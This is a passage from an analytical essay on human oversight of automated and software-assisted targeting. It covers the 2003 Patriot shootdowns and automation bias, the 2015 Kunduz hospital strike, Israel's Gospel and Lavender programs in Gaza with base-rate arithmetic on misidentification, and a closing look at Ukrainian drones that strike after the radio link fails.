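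The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The British board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit had no direct links to headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The board judged that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without IFF.

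Waiting would probably have helped too, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the board believed that the computer would have reclassified it. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had drilled them on generic threats, with little attention to the particular threat from Iraq or to recognising false alarms. In a written statement to Parliament, Ivor Caplin, then a British defence minister, attributed the shootdown to several factors rather than a single cause (Caplin, 2004). The board listed eight contributory factors.

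Eleven days later another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, the launchers were on standby while the control system was in automatic mode. An officer at battalion level saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. Once they were ready, the system fired automatically, although by this account nobody involved had meant to order a launch.

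A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had worked poorly, that batteries had too little information about the aircraft around them, and that the operating procedure was largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That procedure suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software wrongly flagged one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and a crew that believed every alarm would shoot down about four friendly aircraft.

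John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that automation had turned the operators from controllers into monitors, a job that people do badly during long, uneventful watches, and that the army had not trained them for it. Drills taught them the steps of an engagement but much less about when the computer was likely to be wrong, so they trusted it more than its record warranted. Psychologists had been measuring this kind of deference, known as automation bias, in experiments since the 1990s.

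### What it takes to say no

The Patriot crew in Kuwait could have held fire, but they needed a reason to doubt the symbol, and nearly everything they knew about the Tornado came from the system that had produced that symbol. The task force commander in 1988 was in much the same position, although his faulty information came from people. He could have refused Rogers permission to fire, but he had heard only about an F-14.

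So a human veto fails when the person who holds it has no independent information. This does not settle whether people or computers are better at recognising aircraft. The lesson only partly fits Rogers, because the correct altitude was on displays a few feet away. He needed somebody to look at one of them and contradict what he was hearing on the circuit. The officer who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial came closest, but he did not cite the altitude trend, which might have made his suggestion more persuasive.

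Independent information can be ordinary. For the Patriot crew it might have been a data link to the battalion or a list of aircraft due back at the base, and for the Vincennes a second civil-band radio. None of these requires a better algorithm, but each has to be in place before the contact appears, because a crew with one minute to decide has no time to look for it.

### Missiles that no crew can outpace

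Defenders of automatic air defence reply that some targets leave no time for any of this. A ballistic missile arriving at 1.5 kilometres a second covers the last 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. It may land before an operator can read the symbol, ask headquarters and hear back. A salvo is even harder to handle, since one person can't judge ten tracks at once. Hesitation can also get people killed, as on the Stark, whose crew never fired at the missiles that hit it.

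Crowe made a version of this case in his endorsement of the Fogarty inquiry. He defended the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into the crowded Gulf by pointing to Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles along the coast, which could be launched at a few minutes' notice and then arrive within seconds. The Vincennes also carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles without a further command. On the morning of the shootdown, one Phalanx mount was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" set, so that the crew could let it fire at once if a missile appeared.

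The argument is sound for incoming missiles, and Patriot's record supports it. The Defense Science Board credited the system with eight confirmed successes and one probable success against the nine Iraqi missiles. The argument is weaker for Flight 655, which approached at about six miles a minute, and for the Tornado, where even a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. In both cases the crew treated a slower contact as though it were the threat they had prepared for. The F/A-18 is harder for defenders of automation to explain, because the software misclassified it as the kind of target that justifies automatic fire.

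When a machine must fire within seconds, people can still decide beforehand what it may fire at. They can write narrow criteria that match the weapons the enemy actually has, route friendly aircraft away from the batteries, and switch to automatic mode only when an attack is likely. Those are command decisions, and in 2003 commanders and engineers had made several of them badly before the Tornado took off. The British board found that planners had written the return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

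### Changes in air-defence practice

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement and concentrated on equipment and training. He asked the navy to let the large screens show altitude, to make the IFF setting follow the selected track, and to fly some target drones like airliners during live missile exercises. Crowe wanted the screens to show directly whether a contact was climbing or descending. Crist committed to correcting the order that classed every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The navy also began TADMUS, a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, whose experimental displays showed the evidence for and against a contact being hostile.

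After the Tornado was shot down, the commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command called for a control authority to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. Western forces have since replaced Mode 4 with a newer encrypted signal, Mode 5. The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it. Training has proved harder to change than equipment, and Hawley was still pressing the army on training in 2017.

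These reforms have not eliminated misidentification. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, where the group had been defending itself against Houthi drones and missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived.

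## The Kunduz hospital strike of 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship crew watched a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds at it. The air-defence crews, by contrast, had minutes at most. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital as a trauma centre, and dozens of people in the gunship crew's chain of command had received its coordinates. People made every choice, with no software proposing the target, so the strike shows what can go wrong without AI.

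Most of the detail comes from U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), from an inquiry led by Major General William Hickman. It quotes the cockpit recordings at length, but the military blacked out most of the names and many of the times before releasing it. MSF (2015) had published an internal review in November 2015, which drew on staff debriefings, phone records, emails and satellite images.

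### A gunship without a briefing

Taliban fighters captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000, on 28 September. Two days later, American special forces and Afghan units began fighting their way back in and took over the provincial police chief's compound. The Americans had planned the operation using a single 1:50,000 map. They expected to stay for 24 hours but were still there on the night of 2 October. By the previous evening, they had gone more than 60 hours without sleep.

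MSF sent the coordinates of its four sites in Kunduz to the NATO headquarters in Kabul on 29 September. At least 35 people received the trauma centre's position by email before the strike, and the trauma centre had been on the American no-strike list since October 2014. But the procedure for approving an operation did not require anyone to consult that list, and nobody checked the plans to retake Kunduz against it.

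On 2 October the aircraft protecting the compound used up its ammunition, so the special operations command sent an AC-130U, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires guns from its side. It took off 69 minutes early. The crew had only the ground force's position, call sign and radio frequency, without a mission briefing or a chart of protected sites. At 18:47 an officer at the air headquarters emailed the missing material to the aircraft, including the hospital's location. The aircraft's data link failed at 21:09, before the email had come through, and the message's time stamp shows that it arrived on 4 October.

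The air headquarters knew where the hospital was, but that information never reached the crew who would soon be aiming the guns. The broken link only partly explains this, because the aircraft's radios still worked and the crew made five voice reports during the night. Nobody at headquarters checked that the email had arrived or read the coordinates out over the radio, and the crew did not ask for them.

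### The wrong compound

Over Kunduz, the crew evaded a threat from the ground, apparently a missile, and moved to a position where their cameras were less accurate. Afghan special forces were planning to clear a building that they said the Taliban held. It belonged to the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence service. The American ground force commander had his air controller, the soldier who directs aircraft by radio, give the crew the building's coordinates. The coordinates were correct, but from the new position the camera pointed at a field 329 metres from the building.

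The camera operator looked for something that could be the target and found a large complex about 300 metres from the field, which was the hospital. The navigator asked the controller whether the complex was the objective. The controller asked the commander, the commander asked the Afghans, and 15 seconds later the answer came back yes.

The aircraft later moved back over the city, where its cameras were more accurate. When the operator pointed his camera at the coordinates again, it showed a different compound, the NDS building, which he thought looked like a county prison. He told the crew that he wanted to be "100% sure" of the compound before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator replied "Copy". The pilot, who was on the same circuit and had to consent before anyone fired, said nothing.

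The navigator asked the controller on the ground for a better description, but told him that the coordinates had led to an open field, which was no longer true. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings inside it and an arch-shaped gate on the north side. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan noted that much of urban Afghanistan looks like that. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, whereas the NDS building's only vehicle gate was on the south, so the crew settled on the hospital. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that it was the right compound.

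The crew relied on a vague description instead of an accurate set of coordinates, although the radio was working and they had asked a sensible question. The navigator never read out the coordinates of the compound they were watching, and the ground commander never asked for them. Either man could have exposed the mistake by comparing those coordinates with the intended target's.

### A target the commander could not see

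The ground commander was about 500 metres from the NDS building and could not see it, but he did not tell the crew this. His controller referred to the compound "that your sensor is on right now", which suggested to the crew that the controller was watching their video. But his line-of-sight equipment, probably a video receiver, was useless because the unit was short of batteries. The crew therefore relied on the commander to identify the target, while he assumed they were looking at the building his Afghan partners had described.

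When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller immediately replied that the Taliban controlled it and the nine were therefore hostile. The navigator did not pass on that the crew had seen the men walking about and sitting in chairs, and could not make out any weapons. The commander believed the Taliban held the compound solely because of Afghan reports, which were not enough to declare people hostile under the mission's rules.

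The controller then asked the crew to "soften the target". This confused them, and the fire control officer asked his colleagues, "So he wants us to shoot?" The ground commander had authority to call in fire to defend his own troops and certain Afghan units. Only General John Campbell, who commanded the NATO mission and American forces in Afghanistan, could approve a bombardment to prepare for an assault, and nobody had asked him to.

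At about 02:02 the commander requested the strike. He later said he had believed the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective. He had heard gunfire from that direction, and an Afghan officer had told him to strike immediately. The convoy was about nine kilometres from its objective, beside the airfield, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship crew knew this because they had been following the convoy with their infrared camera. A tracking display available to the commander also showed the convoy near the airfield.

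Hickman found the commander's account implausible and concluded that he had wilfully broken the rules of engagement by ordering preparatory fire and calling it self-defence. If Hickman is right, better information about the convoy would not have stopped the strike. If the commander honestly misread the situation, the crew could have corrected him in one sentence, but he did not ask and they did not volunteer the information.

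The navigator also asked the controller which rules of engagement applied, and the controller said self-defence. When the navigator asked whether they should hit the T-shaped building, the controller, who had never seen it, said yes. An officer who later reviewed the recording with his legal adviser thought the strike had been procedurally correct, because the crew had confirmed the target and obtained the commander's authorisation. The crew had no urgent reason to accept the controller's answers. They had plenty of fuel, and Hickman found that they had time to check the target with several headquarters.

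### Thirty minutes or an hour

At 02:07 the gunship's electronic warfare officer radioed the target's coordinates to the air headquarters. He used the wrong procedure, and nobody acknowledged the message or plotted the position. The crew opened fire at 02:08. The hospital had 105 patients, and more than 100 staff and carers had gone to sleep in the basement.

MSF's country representative telephoned the special operations headquarters at Bagram at 02:19. The operations centre there had misunderstood the Afghan plan and sent a Predator drone to watch a prison in the south of the city. Staff now asked the gunship crew for their target's coordinates, and the crew supplied them. Two minutes later the centre asked whether the fire had affected the Kunduz Trauma Center "to the south". The crew said no, because all their fire was hitting the T-shaped building. The question was worded as if the hospital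 were a different building, and the crew believed that it was.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan gives two times for when the centre realised what was happening, 02:25 and 02:33. Nobody there ordered the crew to stop, but an officer called the ground commander, whose controller told the crew to cease fire at 02:38. According to one passage, the crew had fired its last round at the hospital a minute earlier, so the calls may not have shortened the attack.

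The American investigators put the strike's length at 30 minutes and 8 seconds, while MSF's review puts it at about an hour. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan reported that the strike continued for 30 minutes after MSF first alerted the military, which would mean it lasted until at least 02:49. Hickman had the aircraft's video and audio, which should be the best evidence of when its guns fired, but MSF had to write its review without them.

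Both sides at first counted at least 30 dead, and Hickman also counted 37 wounded. By the time the military released his report, MSF (2016) had raised its count of the dead to 42, including 14 of its staff. The American military largely relied on MSF for casualty figures and did not verify the higher number.

In a letter accompanying the review, MSF said the gunship had shot people as they fled the burning building. The American account partly supports this. The controller had named the people in the compound as the next target after the building, and Hickman found that the crew kept firing at people they had not identified as a threat.

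### Reprimands and the war-crimes dispute

Hickman's inquiry identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might call for discipline. Campbell dealt with 12 of them and referred five, including one he had already removed from command, to the head of US Special Operations Command. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* lists suspensions, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, along with boards to review the flight certification of three aircrew members. The commanders chose these administrative measures over criminal charges because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed.

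Campbell accepted that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime. CENTCOM said the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", such as deliberately targeting civilians. MSF argued that the strike was a war crime (Texas Public Radio, 2016). MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", but MSF acknowledged that it did not know why the strike had happened.

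There is no sign in the cockpit recordings that anyone meant to hit a hospital, but an attacker can be reckless without knowing what the building is. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. There was no trial over the Kunduz strike. If there had been, a prosecutor could have pointed to the camera operator's warning, the missing weapons and the safe convoy, and the defence could have answered that the crew kept asking for confirmation and kept getting it.

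The decision about which findings to accept also stayed within the chain of command. Campbell, who had appointed Hickman, rejected several of Hickman's general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike and replaced the recommendations with his own. MSF wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that investigates serious violations of the laws of war, but the American and Afghan governments had not consented by the time MSF released its review.

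### What software could have caught

A program that compared the aim point with the no-strike list could plausibly have prevented the strike. The crew had entered the hospital's position in the fire control system well before they fired, so there was time for a warning. The program would have had to check the aim point because the coordinates from the ground were those of the NDS building, and checking them would not have flagged the hospital. The list would also have had to be on board before take-off, because the data link later failed.

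Simple software could have helped at headquarters too. It could have plotted the coordinates from the 02:07 call automatically, although somebody would have had to react very quickly because the first round was only a minute away. After MSF's call, a match on the screen might have saved the minutes the operations centre spent working out which building was on fire. A program that measured the distance between the requested target and the aim point would have shown a gap of about 400 metres, even if the hospital had been missing from the list. MSF's three other sites in Kunduz were missing from it until 23 October, almost three weeks after the strike.

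The hospital would have been harder to recognise from the air. It had two MSF flags on its roof but no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night, and Hickman thought such a symbol might have prevented the attack. At least one crew member had watched the compound on an earlier flight without realising what it was. Image-recognition software working from the same images might also have failed to identify the hospital.

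Checking the coordinates would not have corrected the belief that the nine men were Taliban fighters, and more data might even have strengthened it. MSF treats the wounded of all sides, and on 30 September, 65 of the hospital's 130 patients were Taliban combatants. American intelligence had also reported visits by two senior Taliban officials, but had no specific reports of anyone using the hospital as a base or weapons store. The gunship crew knew none of this. A system that linked phones and known insurgents to buildings could have marked the hospital as a Taliban site even if every link was accurate, because a hospital treating wounded fighters, who are not lawful targets, could look much like a headquarters in such data.

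## Software-made target lists in Gaza

The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and allied groups attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) prepared air strikes in Gaza with software that links phones and suspected fighters to buildings. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024).

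Within days, the air force used up much of its prewar target bank, which covered hundreds of people and places. Analysts then had to find new targets quickly. Two of the programs they used, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, have become well known. The Gospel suggests buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender suggests people.

### What the Gospel and Lavender do

According to an IDF (2024) statement, last updated in October 2026, the Gospel combines data from many separate databases and suggests objects for an analyst to examine because they may be linked to an armed group. Under the military's procedures, the analyst checks the sources behind the suggestion and decides whether the object is a military target. An authorised intelligence officer must agree, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike.

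A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. It reported that the Gospel is built on hundreds of predictive algorithms and uses a store of intelligence known as "the pool", which includes intercepted communications and satellite images. The Gospel produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the IDF until 2023, said that analysts used to add 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day.

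*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reports that engineers trained the Lavender software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what these members had in common, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to a military wing. People quoted in the NZ Herald said that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone number and address, or appeared in Hamas files. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Other programs, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when they entered their homes.

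In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about Woodcock and Rehak's legal study of Lavender (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the software's method positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers have examples of confirmed members but no matching set of confirmed civilians, and everyone else is unlabeled. That makes it hard to measure how often the software flags a civilian. Woodcock and Rehak rely partly on published journalism for how Lavender works. The Gospel had a related problem. After an earlier war in 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that analysts had thrown away material on things they had examined and rejected, so the software had examples of targets but not of non-targets.

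The program for buildings and the program for people overlap in practice. The Post's sources said that Lavender's scores fed into the Gospel. Kingsley found that officers used systems like the Gospel to compare a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the software flagged the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to check whether he was the right man.

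### What six officers told +972

+972's investigation, published in April 2024, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

They said Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people it had marked and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved it for general use, and officers were to treat its output almost as an order, without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said the number kept changing with "where you set the bar".

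The best-known figure also comes from B., who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day. He was mainly making sure that the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks, and he thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The check would catch the error if a wanted man's wife had his phone, but not if his brother had it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed to a son, a brother or another man.

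Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member. For a battalion or brigade commander, it sometimes accepted more than 100. B. recalled the limit for junior targets falling to five after the first week and later rising again. Officers often attacked these men at home at night, using unguided bombs to save the expensive guided ones.

The officers disagreed on some points. One said that the mass bombing of junior members stopped after a week or two, while another said that the list widened to "everyone" a few weeks into the war. Not all of them were critical, and one argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every low-ranking fighter and has to accept the machine's margin of error.

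### The military's denial

In a reply to the Guardian, which had seen the officers' accounts before publication, the IDF rejected their central claims. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the military may attack. Under its procedures, it said, analysts must examine each case independently, and commanders must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, using the information they have at the time. The military also said that the clear majority of its munitions were guided, and that aircraft computers make unguided bombs accurate. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

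The 2026 version of the longer IDF statement repeats this position. It adds that the two programs create no intelligence that analysts could not obtain without them, and that the programs reduce the risk of error.

Much of the reply concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts can be true, and *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) found them partly consistent. The denial that any system predicts membership is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, in footage that +972 Magazine obtained. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people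 make the decisions.

### What later reporting confirms and corrects

The two American newspaper investigations of December 2024 are the most useful check on the +972 account, because their reporters spoke to many more people. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed over 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Some officers may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so the three investigations may not be fully independent.

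The accounts agree that some officers relied on Lavender alone, but they do not show that everyone did. At least eight officers told the Times that units differed in how much they checked. In some units, officers confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on a listing alone.

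According to the NZ Herald, the military normally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to back up a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked without any corroboration. Vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. So 20 seconds was one officer's practice at one stage, and nobody has shown it was the average.

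About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre. They could have vetted all 37,000 people on the list in a little over six hours at three minutes per person, but at five hours per person they would have needed more than seven weeks of twelve-hour days. The army could therefore have checked the whole list thoroughly, but only if it was willing to strike far more slowly.

The number of civilian deaths the military permitted is now the best-supported part of the story. Kingsley reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, and the Times verified the orders with officers who knew their content. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only when they expected no civilian deaths, and rarely accepted ten or more. A second order, on 8 October, limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger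 to 500 a day, but commanders removed that cap two days later. From November the military halved the per-strike limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. It acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its methods were lawful.

A ceiling of 20 is compatible with the military's claim to assess each strike individually. An officer authorized to risk 20 lives can still refuse a strike that would kill three for little gain. The officers +972 interviewed said this weighing did not happen for junior targets, and the order does not show whether they were right.

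Analysts outside Israel have moved towards the critics' view, with reservations. RUSI at first published the view that software probably found patterns while people created the targets. Its 2024 paper *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledged that the reports on Lavender had upset many assumptions, and concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. It also warned that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems, which is still true in 2026. In September the Venice film festival gave a special jury prize to *Naza*, a documentary in which Israeli soldiers describe the targeting methods. One of its two directors, Yuval Abraham, is a +972 journalist who has long reported on these systems, so the film is a weaker independent check than work by new reporters would be.

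### Telling fighters from civilians in a city

Telling fighters from civilians is hard in a place like Gaza, whatever software an army uses. Fighters can dress like everyone else and go home to apartment blocks at night. Hamas built tunnels under civilian buildings, and several of the officers who criticised the bombing agreed that Hamas kept military equipment close to civilians. Overhead cameras can't follow anyone indoors, so intelligence officers often track a phone instead of a person.

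Phones did not reliably identify their users, because people in Gaza lost, lent and swapped them as families scattered. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender also flagged men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled a militant's. Six officers told the Times that the databases included outdated information.

The military also used phone activity to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. Kingsley describes a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few city blocks in size. It compared current phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with the level before the war, and used the drop to estimate how many people had left. Officers then assumed that the residents of each building had left at the same rate as those of the whole sector.

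An invented case shows how estimating the number of civilians from phone use can produce an undercount. Forty people lived in a block before the war, and phone use in the sector has since fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, so the model estimates that ten people are in the block. But the electricity is off, many phones are dead, and two families from another district have moved in. The real number could be 50. An officer authorized to risk killing up to 20 civilians would approve the strike, believing it was well within his limit.

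Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. From November 2023, officers of the American Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the phone model. The Israeli military rarely counted the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so its officers had almost no way to find out how accurate the model was.

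People also move between the last check and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

Officers had better methods. They sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, and could tell how many floors he had climbed. They could also trace the phones of a building's other known residents, but this might take more than an hour, and early in the war they seldom had that much time for a low-ranking man.

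### Recognising an object and inferring membership

One of the Gospel's algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer quoted in the NZ Herald said that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. This is object recognition, and an analyst can check the result. A second photograph may settle whether the fabric is there, and troops who later reach the site can check for a buried rocket.

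Membership in Hamas's military wing can't be seen in a photograph, so software has to infer it from what a man does and whom he knows. The category is also vague. One of the +972 officers asked whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without pay, or if he left years ago. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If so, the software learned to flag people who behave like civil servants, and it could have matched its training data perfectly and still produced bad targets.

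Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

Many suggestions involve both tasks. An image program can correctly recognise an apartment building. But the claim that Hamas runs a command post on its third floor rests on intercepted calls, informants or information about who lives there, so an error rate measured on images does not show how reliable that claim is.

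Even for objects, there is little public evidence on accuracy. Haaretz reported in 2026, from internal military documents, that Israel's Hermes drones carry software that detects and classifies targets on board, but this doesn't show how often the software is right. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, August 2026) argues that armed forces deploy targeting software without transparent testing. Companies mostly test their models in controlled, static conditions, which reveal little about how hurried staff handle thousands of outputs. The Pentagon claims that new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. No independent party has verified this figure, which measures time rather than accuracy.

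The leaked figures on the accuracy of Israel's software are now old. One comes from a sample in autumn 2023 that showed 90% accuracy, and the other from an undated internal audit that found one language program less accurate than a human officer. The military has had three years since the sample to change its software. In its 2026 statement, the IDF claims fewer errors but gives no number.

A useful test of how well software recognizes targets in a city would include half-hidden objects, old pictures and many harmless lookalikes. The proportion of lookalikes matters as much as the difficulty of the images. If the test images show as many rocket launchers as water tanks, the software will seem more accurate than it is, because a real city has far more water tanks.

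### When most people are not fighters

The same problem is worse with people. Suppose a hypothetical territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and the software finds 90% of the fighters, or 27,000. The accuracy of the target list then depends on how often the software wrongly flags one of the other 970,000 adults.

| Share of civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of everyone flagged |
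|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 27,000 | 2,910 | about 10% |
| 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | about 26% |
| 5% | 27,000 | 48,500 | about 64% |

A program that clears 99 civilians out of 100 sounds excellent, and yet a quarter of its list is wrong. (The total at 1%, 36,700 people, is close to Lavender's reported 37,000 by coincidence.)

Israeli staff reportedly found that 90% of the people they checked from Lavender's list were affiliated with Hamas. That figure describes the make-up of the list, so it is a different quantity from the 90% in this example. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were marked in error. It resembles the top row of the table, where the software wrongly flags only three civilians in a thousand, which would be an impressive result.

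One reason to doubt that it held is that the result depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation with Hamas. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, police and ministries, so a man could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian under the law of war. The sample size is the weakest reason for doubt, since a random sample of 300 would be off by only three or four percentage points.

The figure also applies only to the threshold at which staff took the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Suppose officers in the invented territory lower theirs, so that the software finds 95% of fighters instead of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of civilians instead of 1%. This adds 1,500 fighters and 38,800 civilians to the list, so 96% of the people added are civilians. An officer who still thinks of the system as "90% accurate" will not notice, because individual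 entries look the same as before.

A human check can correct much of this if it uses other evidence. Hearing a man discuss his duties in the military wing provides such evidence, but listening for a male voice on the same phone mostly doesn't, because it assumes the phone was correctly linked to the suspect. The Patriot crew in 2003 made a similar mistake when they queried the Tornado's IFF a second time.

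### Does the software widen what people see?

The best defence of these programs is that they show an analyst more evidence than anyone could gather by hand. The IDF told the Post that they had, if anything, reduced civilian harm. Cross-referencing can clear people as well as incriminate them, for instance when a phone record shows that a suspect has moved out of a house. B. also defended the machine, which he said "did it coldly". He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

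Grief and anger can distort judgment as badly as any algorithm, but the software gives an analyst more evidence only if the analyst looks at it. According to the NZ Herald, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, while senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was. The system may therefore have narrowed the evidence commanders saw, because it removed a reason to ask questions.

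Defenders also point to the lack of time. Amy Neustein, in an opinion piece for Israel National News that Lebanon24 summarised in 2026, argues that the army could not check everything by hand because of the hostages and foreign pressure to end the war quickly. She says an army limited to human checks might have used less precise methods. She does not consider the option of attacking fewer people. One officer quoted by +972 said the army stopped bombing junior members at home mainly to save munitions. If the army could hold back for that reason, it could probably also have waited for a second source.

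### Who set the level of harm

Another objection is that the attention to AI is misplaced. On this view, commanders caused the harm by deciding whom to attack and how many bystander casualties they would accept, and the software only carried out their choices.

The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, supports them. When Israel struck his home in 2014, it telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 an Israeli jet struck without warning the house where he was visiting his siblings. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so it did not need Lavender to find him. But the order of 7 October had made warnings optional and allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians.

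Commanders also chose to pursue the lowest-ranking fighters and to use one-ton bombs. If they had kept the 2014 rules, the same software would have led to far fewer deaths. I think the objection is right up to this point.

It goes too far when it treats the software as neutral. The total harm depends on both the number of strikes and the number of civilians the army accepts putting at risk in each. A limit of 20 civilians per target puts up to 1,000 at risk across 50 targets and up to 100,000 across 5,000. When the army attacked only a few dozen senior men at home, officers could build each case by hand. They could not have done that for tens of thousands of junior members, so the order to pursue those members would have had much less effect without automated lists.

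Software calculates the score, but a human decides whether a score of 80 or 70 is enough to set aside the legal presumption that someone whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Lowering the threshold on a day with few targets changes who counts as an enemy fighter, which seems like a decision for a senior commander.

Junior officers seem to have made some of these choices on their own. One told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system, without orders, because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He also said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

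## Drones in Ukraine that attack after the radio link fails

In Gaza, an officer could refuse a target suggested by software until the strike. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose the ability to call off a strike mid-attack because the radio link to the drone fails. The Russian and Ukrainian armies now fit drones with software that can finish the attack without the link. Russia has also sent out drones that pick a target with no one monitoring them.

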